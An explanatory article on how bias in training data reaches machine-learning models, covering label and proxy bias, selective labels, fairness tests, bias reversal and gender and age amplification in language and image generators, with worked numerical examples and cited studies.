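# Bias in training data: tracing it, correcting it, and deciding whether models should reflect the world as it is or as it should be

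## What does it mean to say that training data are biased?

Training data are the recorded examples a machine-learning model learns from, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid, past job applications and what the managers decided, captioned photographs, and text from the web. People and institutions usually produced these records for some purpose other than training a model. Critics who call such data biased may mean that the records are wrong about the world, or that the records are right but the world they describe is unjust. These complaints need different evidence and remedies, and much of the argument about biased AI comes from confusing them.

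### How a model learns from examples

Most systems that make predictions about people use supervised learning, in which each training example pairs features, the facts available at the moment of decision, with a label, the recorded answer that the model has to predict. In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) give the example of a model that helps a bank assess loan applications. The features include income, family status and credit history, and the label is 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject".

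Training is a search. Write x for the features and y for the label, and suppose there are N examples. The training software looks for a function f (the model) that makes this total as small as possible:

L(f) = (f(x₁) − y₁)² + (f(x₂) − y₂)² + … + (f(x_N) − y_N)²

Each term is the squared difference between a guess and the recorded answer, so the total shrinks as the guesses get closer to the records. Developers also use other formulas, but the principle is much the same. After the search, the bank applies f to people who weren't in the data, hoping the old patterns hold for them too.

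Training favours models that agree with the labels, whatever the labels record, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning. A dataset may link smoking with cancer, which is useful knowledge, and girls with pink, which is a stereotype. A learning algorithm has no general way to tell these apart, because the difference lies in social norms and moral judgement. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) conclude in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that a technique built to fit the data will replicate the bias in the data, and that there is no reason to expect it to remove that bias.

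Complaints about bias usually concern groups of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, that has been a basis for unjustified treatment. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in question. In symbols, it is P(Y = 1 | G = g), the probability that the outcome Y is 1 for a person in group g. If 80 of every 100 borrowers in a group repay their loans, the group's base rate of repayment is 80%.

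Deleting the column that records people's group, as some developers have done, often fails to keep that information from a model, because the model can recover it from the remaining features. *Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com. In the United States, visiting the site was slightly correlated with being female, far too weakly to reveal anyone's sex. But a browsing history contains many such weak correlations, and a model can combine them to infer sex fairly well.

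### Wrong about the world, or right about an unjust one

"Bias" had technical meanings long before it became a term of criticism. In machine learning, for example, "inductive bias" is a preference for some functions over others, and Hellström and his co-authors explain that no model could generalise without it. More recent definitions are broad. Birhane's (2026) definition in *Algorithmic Bias*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, includes "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" performance or outcomes along lines such as race and gender. This covers what people object to reasonably well, but it groups "unjust" with "inaccurate", and a dataset can be one without being the other.

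Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, separate them with a picture in three stages:

world as it should and could be → world as it is → world according to data

Statistical bias is a gap between the world as it is and the world as the data represent it, caused by an unrepresentative sample or inaccurate measurements. Past injustice creates a second gap, between the world as it is and the world as it should be. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias, and Suresh and Guttag (2019) call it historical bias in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*.

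Lending data can contain both selection bias and measurement error. Selection bias arises when some people are more likely than others to enter the data. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Measurement error arises when some credit records count only repayments to formal banks. Immigrant communities, at least historically, borrowed more through informal channels, so such records understate how reliably those borrowers repaid. Both problems are statistical, and better records would, at least in principle, expose them.

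A bank may hold accurate, representative figures on applicants' incomes in a population where women are systematically paid less. An audit of the figures would find no error, but a model that uses income to decide who gets a loan may carry the wage gap into lending. An earlier version of Suresh and Guttag's paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), has a simpler example. Women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, which raises the question of whether an image search for "CEO" should return 5% women. Suresh and Guttag leave the answer to the people affected and other stakeholders, who would have to judge what harm each result might do. They accept that this judgement may go against the data even when the data are perfect. By the time of the paper, Google had changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

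The two kinds of bias often occur together. If police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, arrest records will overstate crime there relative to other places, which is a statistical fault with an unjust cause. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a perfect measure of crime, which would remove the statistical fault. They hold that the data would still be biased in a normative sense, since crime rates reflect unequal social structures and even the definition of a crime can be slanted. Not everyone will agree, which is a weakness of judging bias against the world as it should be. Anyone can observe the world as it is, at least in principle, but how it should be is a moral question, and people who agree on every fact may still answer it differently.

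### Where bias enters

Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of harm between the world a system learns about and the system's eventual use. Historical bias exists in the world before anyone collects data. Representation bias arises when the sample contains too few examples of some group. About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a dataset widely used in computer vision, came from the United States and 1% from China, and models trained on it were markedly worse at recognising bridegrooms, for example, in photographs from Pakistan or India. Even a sample that matches the population can have this problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of the examples. Measurement bias arises when developers use something they can record in place of something they can't, such as a credit score for creditworthiness.

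The other four arise from how the model is built, tested and used. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same feature means different things. Learning bias comes from training choices that widen gaps in performance. For instance, shrinking a model to save memory tends to preserve what it learned about common cases but lose what it learned about rare ones. Evaluation bias comes from test data that under-represent the people the model serves badly, so its poor performance for them goes unnoticed. Deployment bias comes from using a system for something other than its purpose, as when a court uses a score designed to predict reoffending to help set the length of a sentence.

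It matters which of these is at work because they need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. The model improves when she adds records of more women who had heart attacks, because her original data had too few. Her colleague has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, trained on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it rarely picks women. He also adds many more examples of women, but the model doesn't improve, because the raters scored women too low and the new ratings have the same error.

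### A hiring example

Suppose an employer has two groups of applicants, A and B, each with 100 people, 50 of whom are qualified. Past managers hired all 50 qualified people in A but only 30 of the 50 in B, and they hired no unqualified people from either group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 50 |
| Hired | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified but rejected | 0 | 20 |

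The hiring decision should depend on whether an applicant is qualified, but being qualified is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly. The employer's files therefore lack the "qualified" row. They contain applications and hiring decisions, and a developer who trains on them will probably use "hired" as the label. "Hired" is then a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. It is wrong for 20 people, all in group B. Researchers call this label bias, an error in the labels that differs systematically between groups.

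In the files, the base rates are 50% in A and 30% in B, while the true rate in both is 50%. A model that predicts the managers' decisions well will give qualified people in A a score of about 1 and those in B an average score of about 0.6, since managers hired 30 of the 50 qualified people in B. Adding another hundred applicants from B would not help if the same managers had judged them in the same way, because they would have hired 60 of 100 qualified people in total, which is still 0.6.

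### Two tests of fairness

Researchers have proposed many formal tests of whether a model treats groups fairly, and two matter most here. In these tests, Ŷ is the model's prediction, where 1 means "hire"; Y is the true outcome, where 1 means "qualified"; and G is the group.

**Statistical parity**, also known as demographic parity, requires each group to receive the favourable prediction at the same rate:

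P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a standard under which the people who receive a given classification should have the same demographics as the population they come from. A model that copied the managers would fail this standard because it would recommend 50% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B. Group B would then make up half the applicants but only 37.5% of the hires.

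This formula does not include the true outcome Y. For that reason, the survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends statistical parity when flawed or biased measurement has made the label untrustworthy. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, consider the same feature a serious defect. An employer could satisfy statistical parity by hiring the 50 qualified people in A and 50 unqualified people in B. They also point out that when the true base rates differ between groups, even a perfectly accurate model will fail the test.

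Their alternative is **equal opportunity**, which looks only at people who have the good outcome and requires the model to recognise them at the same rate in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The model that copies the managers also fails this test, since it selects 50 of the 50 qualified people in A (100%) and 30 of the 50 in B (60%). But that calculation uses the "qualified" row, which the employer does not have. If "hired" replaces "qualified", the model selects 50 of 50 in A and 30 of 30 in B, and passes. Hardt and colleagues warned that the measurement of the target might itself be unreliable or biased.

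How far the tests diverge in practice depends on the base rates. Hardt and colleagues applied both to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, grouping people by race and using recorded default as the outcome. A lender that met equal opportunity would have kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, against 69.8% under statistical parity. In the hiring example, the true base rates are equal, so hiring the 50 qualified people in each group satisfies both tests.

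### What should the model learn?

The employer cannot tell from the files alone whether a model trained on them should learn 50 and 30, 50 and 50, or something else. Given the full table, 50 and 50 seems clearly right, but the files would look the same if the managers had judged everyone correctly and only 30 people in B had been qualified. If that were the case, and the reason was worse schooling, the records would be accurate and the bias historical. Equal opportunity would then allow 50 and 30. Statistical parity would require the employer to hire some unqualified people from B or turn away qualified people from A.

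The question is therefore partly a factual one about how the files came to show 30, and partly a moral one about what an employer or developer owes to people whom the world has already treated unfairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses whether our obligations about data are purely epistemic, and so end with accurate and representative records, or whether they extend to what accurate records perpetuate. Chouldechova and Roth think that correcting data generally requires either knowing how the measurement went wrong or judging what the data would look like in an unbiased world. An assumption about how the records relate to the construct is called a worldview, and the records alone cannot confirm it.

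They add that the accuracy lost to a correction is visible at once, while the benefits depend on believing that the observed world should not be copied. The hiring example shows how misleading that loss can be. A model that recommended exactly the 100 qualified applicants would make no mistakes, but it would score 90% in a test against the employer's files because it disagrees with the managers about 20 people out of 200.

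## How does bias in past decisions and records reach a predictive model?

A predictive model can take on bias through the answers it learns to predict, the facts it predicts them from, or the mix of people in its data. Most of the cases that researchers discuss involve one or more of these mechanisms:

- biased labels, where the recorded answer is a past decision by people who treated one group worse;
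- proxy labels, where the recorded answer measures something other than what matters, and the mismatch differs between groups;
- unequal measurement error in the features, where the same entry in a file means different things for different groups;
- under-representation, where a group supplies too few examples;
- selective labels, where the records contain outcomes only for people whom someone hired, lent to or released.

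Biases in past decisions and records don't all push a model's predictions in the same direction, so the slogan "bias in, bias out" is an unreliable guide to what a model will do.

### Labels that record a biased decision

In the hiring example, a model fitted to the managers' decisions gives qualified people a score of 1 in group A but only 0.6 in group B. If nothing in the features distinguishes the 30 people in B whom the managers hired from the 20 they turned away, the model must give all 50 the same score, s. Their share of the squared error is

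30(1 − s)² + 20s²

which is smallest at s = 30/50 = 0.6. Training has worked as intended, and the managers' hiring rates have become the model's scores.

The effect on applicants depends on how the employer uses those scores. If it fills 80 places from the top of the list, it takes 50 people from A and 30 from B, just as the managers did. If it has only 50 places, they all go to A. But if it accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, it takes all 100 qualified people and the managers' bias disappears from the decisions. (Had the managers hired only 20 of the 50, the score would be 0.4 and the same cut-off would exclude all of B.)

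Testing the model against the same records may not expose the problem. Suppose the 20 qualified people who were rejected all had evening degrees, which the managers disliked, and nobody else had one. A model could learn this pattern and match all 200 decisions, giving it an accuracy of 100%. A model that picked exactly the qualified people would have an accuracy of 90%, because it would differ from the managers on those 20. A developer who chose the more accurate model would choose the one that copies the managers.

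Real bias is usually subtle. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) assumes a decision-maker who tries to be accurate but is biased against some group, so the recorded labels stay as close to the true ones as the bias allows. If the bias is a departure from statistical parity, this assumption implies that it multiplies the odds of a favourable label by the same factor for everyone in the group. Borderline applicants then lose most. With a factor of one half, a 50% chance of a favourable label falls to 33%, while a 90% chance falls to 82%.

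The student lender Earnest used labels of this kind, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, and agreed in a 2025 settlement to pay the state $2.5 million. In its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the office alleged that Earnest had designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions, which the office considered arbitrary and unfair. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override a model's recommendation at their discretion, with no written policy on exceptions, and applicants in similar financial circumstances sometimes got different results. Earnest denies the allegations, and because it settled, no court has tested them.

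### Why deleting the group variable often fails

Suppose the employer deletes the column that records group. If nothing else in the files differs between A and B, the model can't tell the groups apart, so it gives all 100 qualified people the same score, 0.8, because the managers hired 80 of them.

Now suppose that 45 of the 50 qualified people in B went to a certain college, and only 5 of the 50 in A did. The managers hired 27 of those 45 and all 5 from A, so qualified graduates of the college get a score of 32/50, or 0.64. Among the other qualified applicants, the managers hired all 45 from A and 3 of the 5 from B, so these applicants get a score of 48/50, or 0.96. The average score for qualified people is now about 0.93 in A and 0.67 in B. A single imperfect stand-in for group membership preserves almost two-thirds of the original gap of 0.4, and the five people from A who attended the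 college also get the lower score. With more features of this kind, the gap would move back towards 0.4.

Jiang and Nachum describe ignoring group features as largely ineffective because other features can stand in for them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites a CV-screening tool for which Amazon was widely criticised. The tool penalised the word "women", as in "captain of women's crew team", so it could disadvantage women without a column for sex. In the Earnest case, the alleged stand-in was the average default rate at an applicant's college, which one of the company's models used until September 2017. The Attorney General's Office alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. A college's default rate may also help predict whether its graduates will repay, which makes such a variable harder to give up than the group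 column itself.

Deleting a trait such as gender from a model's inputs can also backfire when a person makes the final decision. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021), Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess asked people to estimate how well others had done on a mathematics test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar test-takers. When that average pooled men and women, participants rated women lower than men overall, although women had in fact done better. When participants saw separate averages for men and women, the gap in their estimates was indistinguishable from zero. The pooled average had given them no information to correct a mistaken belief. These results are preliminary and concern one task, but many lenders, courts and employers also use a model's output as advice to a person.

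### Records that stand in for what matters

Managers who decide whom to hire are at least trying to judge who is qualified, but other labels record a different event from the one that matters to the decision. A judge deciding on a sentence wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime, but the data show only whether the police caught someone. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, point to evidence that police arrest black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime, and conclude that recorded reoffending is probably a racially biased proxy for actual reoffending.

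The effect on a model can be shown with an invented town that has two neighbourhoods of 200 people each. In both, 100 people are persistent offenders, with an 80% chance of offending in any year, and 100 are occasional offenders, with a 20% chance. Behaviour is the same in the two neighbourhoods, but the police catch half of all offenders in the heavily policed one and a quarter in the other. The example compares only the people in each neighbourhood who were not arrested last year.

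| People with no arrest last year | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150 | 175 |
| Of whom persistent offenders | 60 | 80 |
| Offend this year | 44% | 47% |
| Police arrest them this year | 22% | 12% |

A model trained to predict arrests would rate people in the heavily policed neighbourhood almost twice as risky, even though they are slightly less likely to offend.

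Bias reaches the model through both the label and a feature. The label is wrong because an arrest this year depends on where the police are as well as on what people do. The feature, arrest history, has unequal measurement error, so no arrest last year is better evidence of good behaviour where the police catch half of offenders than where they catch a quarter. Every risk tool examined in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) computes its scores from arrest history and demographic attributes other than race, ethnicity and gender. Leaving those three out does not correct the arrest history.

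The town follows the reasoning of Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Their target is the widespread view that a developer should give a model all the available data, since useless features will do no harm. They prove that this can fail when the label is a proxy. Let Z be a feature such as neighbourhood, and let X be the other features, such as past arrests. If predictions depend on Z in a straight line, leaving Z out improves predictions of the true outcome whenever, among people with the same X,

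Z is positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse.

In the town, heavy policing goes with more arrests but less offending among people with the same record, so the developer should leave out neighbourhood. The model will then predict crime better, although it will predict arrests less well. But if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features, extra information helps, as the usual advice says.

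A developer can calculate how a variable correlates with arrests, but usually not how it correlates with offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county and compared a model that used age and past arrests with one that also used the level of policing where the arrest took place. Because nobody knew who had reoffended, they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The model without the policing level did better if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, while the model that included it did better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The researchers could not determine from the arrest data which assumption was true.

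Researchers who test these risk tools have often used arrests for violent crimes because they believed these reflect offending more accurately than other arrests do. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined that belief in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* by comparing how likely Black and White violent offenders were to be arrested. They found a mismatch between re-arrest and reoffending even for violent crimes.

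In one medical case, researchers could compare the proxy with something closer to the truth. Some health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Obermeyer and colleagues made this practice well known as a source of racial bias. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data to train two models to predict costs. One used 150 features, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, whatever the size of the programme, and it also enrolled more Black patients. Deleting features helped here, probably because past costs partly reflect access to care.

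*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) found a similar effect from changing the label. The study compared Black and White patients whom a model had placed in the high-risk group, using a measure of how readily a model learns from each group's data. The racial difference on this measure was 0.47 when the model predicted total costs. When it predicted active chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the margin of error allowed for a difference of up to 0.16.

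Choosing a medical label instead of a financial one doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations from 2024, warns that bias can affect every type of label, including an expert's reading of a scan and the output of an instrument that performs differently across groups.

### Too few examples

A group can lose out even when every label and feature is correct. Suppose a bank has lent to 10,000 people in A and 100 in B, and 80% of each group repaid. The standard error of a repayment rate, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved it, is

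√(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

where n is the number of borrowers. That comes to 0.4 percentage points for A and 4 for B. Allowing two standard errors either way, the bank can place A's true rate between about 79% and 81%, but B's only between 72% and 88%. A cautious bank that lends only when it is confident of a rate above 75% would accept A and refuse B, although the two groups have repaid equally well.

In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) argue that members of a minority should not be disadvantaged by a model's uncertainty, especially when past exclusion caused it. For example, a bank may have few records of a group because it used to turn that group away.

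Under-representation also affects what the model learns. If 5% of the examples come from B, a model that is right about everyone in A and wrong about half of B is 97.5% accurate overall. Training to reduce average error gives little weight to B, and a developer who looks only at the overall figure may not notice the problem.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Past refusals also leave gaps in the data, because a bank doesn't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose 100 people in group B apply for loans, the bank lends to 40, and 36 of them repay. The repayment rate among the borrowers is 90%. If all 60 refused applicants would have defaulted, the rate for all 100 applicants would be 36%, and if all 60 would have repaid, it would be 96%. The bank's records are compatible with anything in between. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

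More records of the same kind won't solve this, since the bank would still know nothing about the people it refuses. The developer has to deal with the missing outcomes somehow. One option is to train only on people whose outcomes are known. Another is to count every refusal as a failure, which Lee and colleagues warn would especially harm marginalised groups. A third is to predict the decision itself instead of the outcome. Li and colleagues report that companies selling hiring software commonly train models to predict the recruiter's decision, or treat everyone who didn't get an interview as someone the firm would not have hired.

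### Testing "bias in, bias out"

The choice between these options can determine whether a model copies a bias or reverses it. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proves this for decision-makers who judge people accurately but apply a different standard to one group. In the paper's hiring version, managers require higher predicted performance from Black applicants than from white ones. The managers also have useful information that is missing from the data, such as how an applicant came across in person.

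Suppose many applicants from two groups, A and B, have identical CVs. In each group, a third interview strongly and would have a 90% chance of performing well in the job. A third are middling, with a 60% chance, and a third are weak, with a 30% chance, so the average in each group is 60%. Managers hire the strong and middling applicants from A but only the strong ones from B, and the files don't record how anyone interviewed. A model given each person's CV and group will then learn one of the following.

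| What the model learns to predict | Training data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good performance | People hired | 75% | 90% |
| Being hired | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Being hired and performing well, with everyone else counted as a failure | All applicants | 50% | 30% |

The model trained on the performance of people who were hired comes to favour B, the group the managers discriminated against. The managers hired only the strongest members of B, so B's hires perform better on average. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In the other two rows, the model inherits the managers' bias because their decisions are part of the label.

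The formula behind bias reversal is short:

average performance of those hired = average for all applicants in the group + average advantage of those who cleared the bar

The model's prediction is 60 + 15 = 75% for A and 60 + 30 = 90% for B. A higher hiring bar raises the second term, so the prediction for B is further from the truth, but the error is in B's favour. If managers instead lowered the bar for B and hired all three types, the model would predict 60% for B and 75% for A, which would work against the group they had tried to help.

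Rambachan and Roth illustrated the result with records of police stops in New York from 2008 to 2013. In this setting, bias means that officers search African Americans on weaker grounds. The researchers took stops that had led to a search and "undid" some of the searches, creating artificial datasets with different degrees of bias. They hid the officers' stated reasons for the stop from the model to simulate unrecorded information. As the bias grew, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half. Models that predicted the search itself, or that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more African Americans there. Because the researchers built the bias to fit their theory, the exercise shows that the mechanism can operate on realistic data, but not how often it does.

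Bias reversal needs several conditions at once. The outcome must be recorded only for the people selected, and it must be measured fairly. If supervisors underrate hired members of B, the effect may shrink or disappear. The managers must discriminate by setting a higher bar for B rather than, for example, by judging B less accurately, and they must have useful information that the model lacks. The reversal persists after the group variable is deleted if other features reveal group membership completely. If they reveal it only in part, the gap between groups may widen or narrow.

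The study by Li and colleagues provides some evidence on whether recruiters have that useful information. It covers 88,666 applications, made between 2016 and 2019, for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company that rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs. The company assigned CVs to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot quality that the data missed, applicants who got past the strict ones should have done better later, but they were no more likely to end up with a job. One of the conditions for bias reversal therefore seems to have been absent at this company. However, its recruiters never met the applicants, and managers who do might learn more.

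Li and colleagues then compared the recruiters' choices with those of two models. A standard model, trained on which interviewed applicants the company went on to hire, would have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews from 9.4% to 4.2%, in a pool where 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. An estimated 32% of the model's choices would have ended in a hire, compared with 10% of the recruiters'. But managers also decided who was hired, and Li and colleagues accept that those decisions may be biased. The fall to 4.2% could come from biased labels, sparse data on Black and Hispanic applicants, or real differences in how well candidates suited the jobs, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

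The second model dealt with sparse data directly. It scored each applicant as

predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

where the uncertainty term is larger for people unlike those already in the data. This approach, known as exploration, favours applicants about whom the company has most to learn. It would have raised the Black and Hispanic share of interviews to 24.3%, with an estimated 27% of its choices ending in a hire. A version without race, ethnicity or gender also selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. These are reconstructions from old files, in which the outcomes of people who never got an interview had to be inferred from similar people who did.

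Exploration can supply the outcomes that selective labels leave out, but it means acting on some predictions that may turn out badly. Lee and colleagues found in simulations that a lender could reduce disparities by exploring without losing money overall. They also warn that many exploring systems make some choices at random, so two applicants with the same features may get different decisions. That might breach European non-discrimination law, and in criminal justice the harm from experimenting on people may be impossible to justify.

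## Do language and image models copy, exaggerate or reverse the patterns in their data?

Models do all three, and the answer for a given model depends on what researchers compare its outputs with. The predictive models in the previous section make predictions about real people, whereas generative models produce new text or images. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions. If a user asks for a picture of an engineer, the model has to give the engineer an apparent sex, age and race, even if the user specified none. Because the engineer isn't a real person, no single picture can be inaccurate in these respects, so researchers generate many pictures and look at the proportions of each apparent sex, age group and race.

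Let W be the percentage of women among engineers in the world, D the percentage among engineers in the training data, and M the percentage among the engineers a model generates. Then

M − W = (D − W) + (M − D)

The left side compares outputs with the world. The first term on the right compares the data with the world, and the second compares outputs with the data. These two terms can cancel. If women are 20% of real engineers, 30% of those in the data and 20% of those in the outputs, the model looks accurate only because one error has offset another. Writers often use "amplification" for a gap in any of these comparisons, which makes it unclear where the gap arose. A distortion already in the data needs a different remedy from one that training or prompting adds.

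### Data against the world

Age is a good test of the first comparison because, unlike competence or warmth, it can be checked against facts. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared how old women and men look online with their real ages in the American workforce, where census data show no systematic age difference between the sexes. The study used the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 English words for social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", from a dataset built for *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024). Three people judged the sex and age group of each face, and on average they placed women in younger groups than men.

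The same pattern appeared in photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. Women were 6.5 years younger than men on the film website IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. These photographs may well be accurate records of celebrities. But if the film industry prefers younger women, photographs of film stars will still misrepresent the ages of women in general, which is a form of selection bias.

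The comparison with the census is much coarser than the image data because official figures on age by sex cover only five broad industries. The researchers matched 867 of their categories to census occupations and averaged the images within each industry. The relationship between gender and age in the images correlated only weakly with that in the census (0.13, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). In sales, services, and production and transport, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but men looked older in the images. With only five industry averages, the researchers can't tell whether the images are inaccurate for a particular job, such as surgeon, in which women may really be younger.

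To measure patterns in text, the researchers used language models. GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, represents words and sentences as points in a space where similar meanings lie close together. Categories closer to sentences about men were also closer to sentences about older people, with a correlation of 0.87, and eight other models showed similar patterns. This method mixes two of the comparisons, because it can't show whether the link between men and age was just as strong in the text or whether training strengthened it.

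In the résumé experiment, in June 2024, researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. They supplied male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The model made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger on average than those with men's names, and gave them 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. The researchers then had the model score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age added about 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, or roughly one point over 30 years. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored above young men.

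Guilbeault and colleagues describe this as amplification. Their experiment shows that the résumés differ from the real workforce in the same direction as online images. It can't show that the model exaggerated its training data, because OpenAI has not published those data.

### Outputs against the training data

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could make the second comparison because they studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developers trained it on a public collection of captioned web images called LAION. Bias amplification, in this strict sense, is a stronger link between group and outcome in a model's outputs than in its training data. For each occupation, they measured it as

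A = |M − 50| − |D − 50|

where M and D are again the percentages of women in the outputs and the data. If women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, A is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. A negative value means that the model has moved towards an even split.

The formula treats 50% as unbiased, whatever the real share of women in the occupation. It would also give a model a score of zero for turning 25% women into 75%, since both are 25 points from 50%. Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations in which the majority gender changed, so their average covers exaggeration and moderation but not reversal.

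It may seem odd that a model trained to fit its data would exaggerate them. In language models, one cause is the way software chooses words from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how strongly it favours likely words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Take a model that has learned to continue a story about an engineer with "he" 75% of the time and "she" 25% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "she" becomes

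0.25² / (0.25² + 0.75²) = 10%

The model has learned the proportions in its data correctly, but sampling then exaggerates them. At a temperature close to zero, almost every engineer it generated would be a man.

Seshadri and colleagues found that much of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification of gender bias came from differences between their prompts and the training captions. They generated images for 62 occupations with four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with training images whose captions named the same occupation. Amplification averaged 12.57 percentage points. However, the prompts never mentioned gender, while about 60% of the captions did, and caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, captions specified the gender of 68% of the female mechanics in the data but only 30% of the male ones.

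In the engineer example, women appeared in 40% of the training images whose captions gave a gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't, or 25% overall. A prompt that leaves out gender resembles the second kind of caption. Women appeared in 10% of the images the model generated from such a prompt, so it copied the exact proportion in the training images with similar captions.

The researchers then repeated the measurement with training images whose captions were more like the prompts.

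| Training images used in the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |

Similar wording also rules out some differences in meaning. For example, captions containing "president" often referred to the head of a company or association, but the short prompts mostly produced images of heads of state.

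In a final test, the researchers used the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure is misleadingly low because many of these captions state the person's gender, and the model only had to follow them. For captions that didn't state gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Some amplification also remained unexplained in the earlier tests, where it was still 8.72 points after both corrections with the prompt "A portrait photo of".

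The gap still affects users because they type short prompts, and someone who asks for an engineer will see fewer women than the training images of engineers contain. But the explanation suggests a remedy, which is to rewrite training captions to resemble users' prompts. Adding more pictures of women engineers might achieve little if every new picture were captioned "female engineer".

Researchers have reported amplification in language models too. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) cites a study by Thaler and others that traced links between gender and occupation from Dolma, a text collection, into OLMo-7B, a language model. The links were stronger in the model's outputs than in the text. Any such comparison must account for the problem that Seshadri and colleagues found, because writers may also specify "a female engineer"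 but rarely "a male engineer".

### Outputs against the world

Most developers don't publish their training data, so most audits use the third comparison. It requires a reference distribution, which is a measured group composition such as census shares. The result depends on which distribution the researchers choose.

In *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021), Kirk, Jun and colleagues compared the smallest version of GPT-2 with American labour statistics from 2019. They had the model complete sentences such as "The woman works as a …" 396,000 times, varying details such as gender, ethnicity and religion. They calculated what share of the people in each job would be women if the workforce matched the completions. The results were close to the real shares, but slightly less segregated by gender. On average, GPT-2 put the share of women 8.7 percentage points too high in jobs where fewer than a quarter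 of workers were women, and 6.5 points too low in jobs where more than three-quarters were.

The same completions look much more stereotyped when we measure how women are distributed across jobs. The five most common jobs for women accounted for 41% of the women GPT-2 described, compared with 17% of American women. It made 11% of women nurses, when the real figure was about 4%. Kirk and colleagues measured both the chance that a nurse is a woman and the chance that a woman is a nurse. A model can be badly wrong about the second even if it is right about the first. Suppose that there are equal numbers of working women and men, and that 4% of the women and 0.5% of the men are nurses. Women are then 89% of nurses. If a model raises these figures to 11% and 2%, women are 85% of its nurses, which is slightly closer to parity, although the share of women who are nurses has almost tripled.

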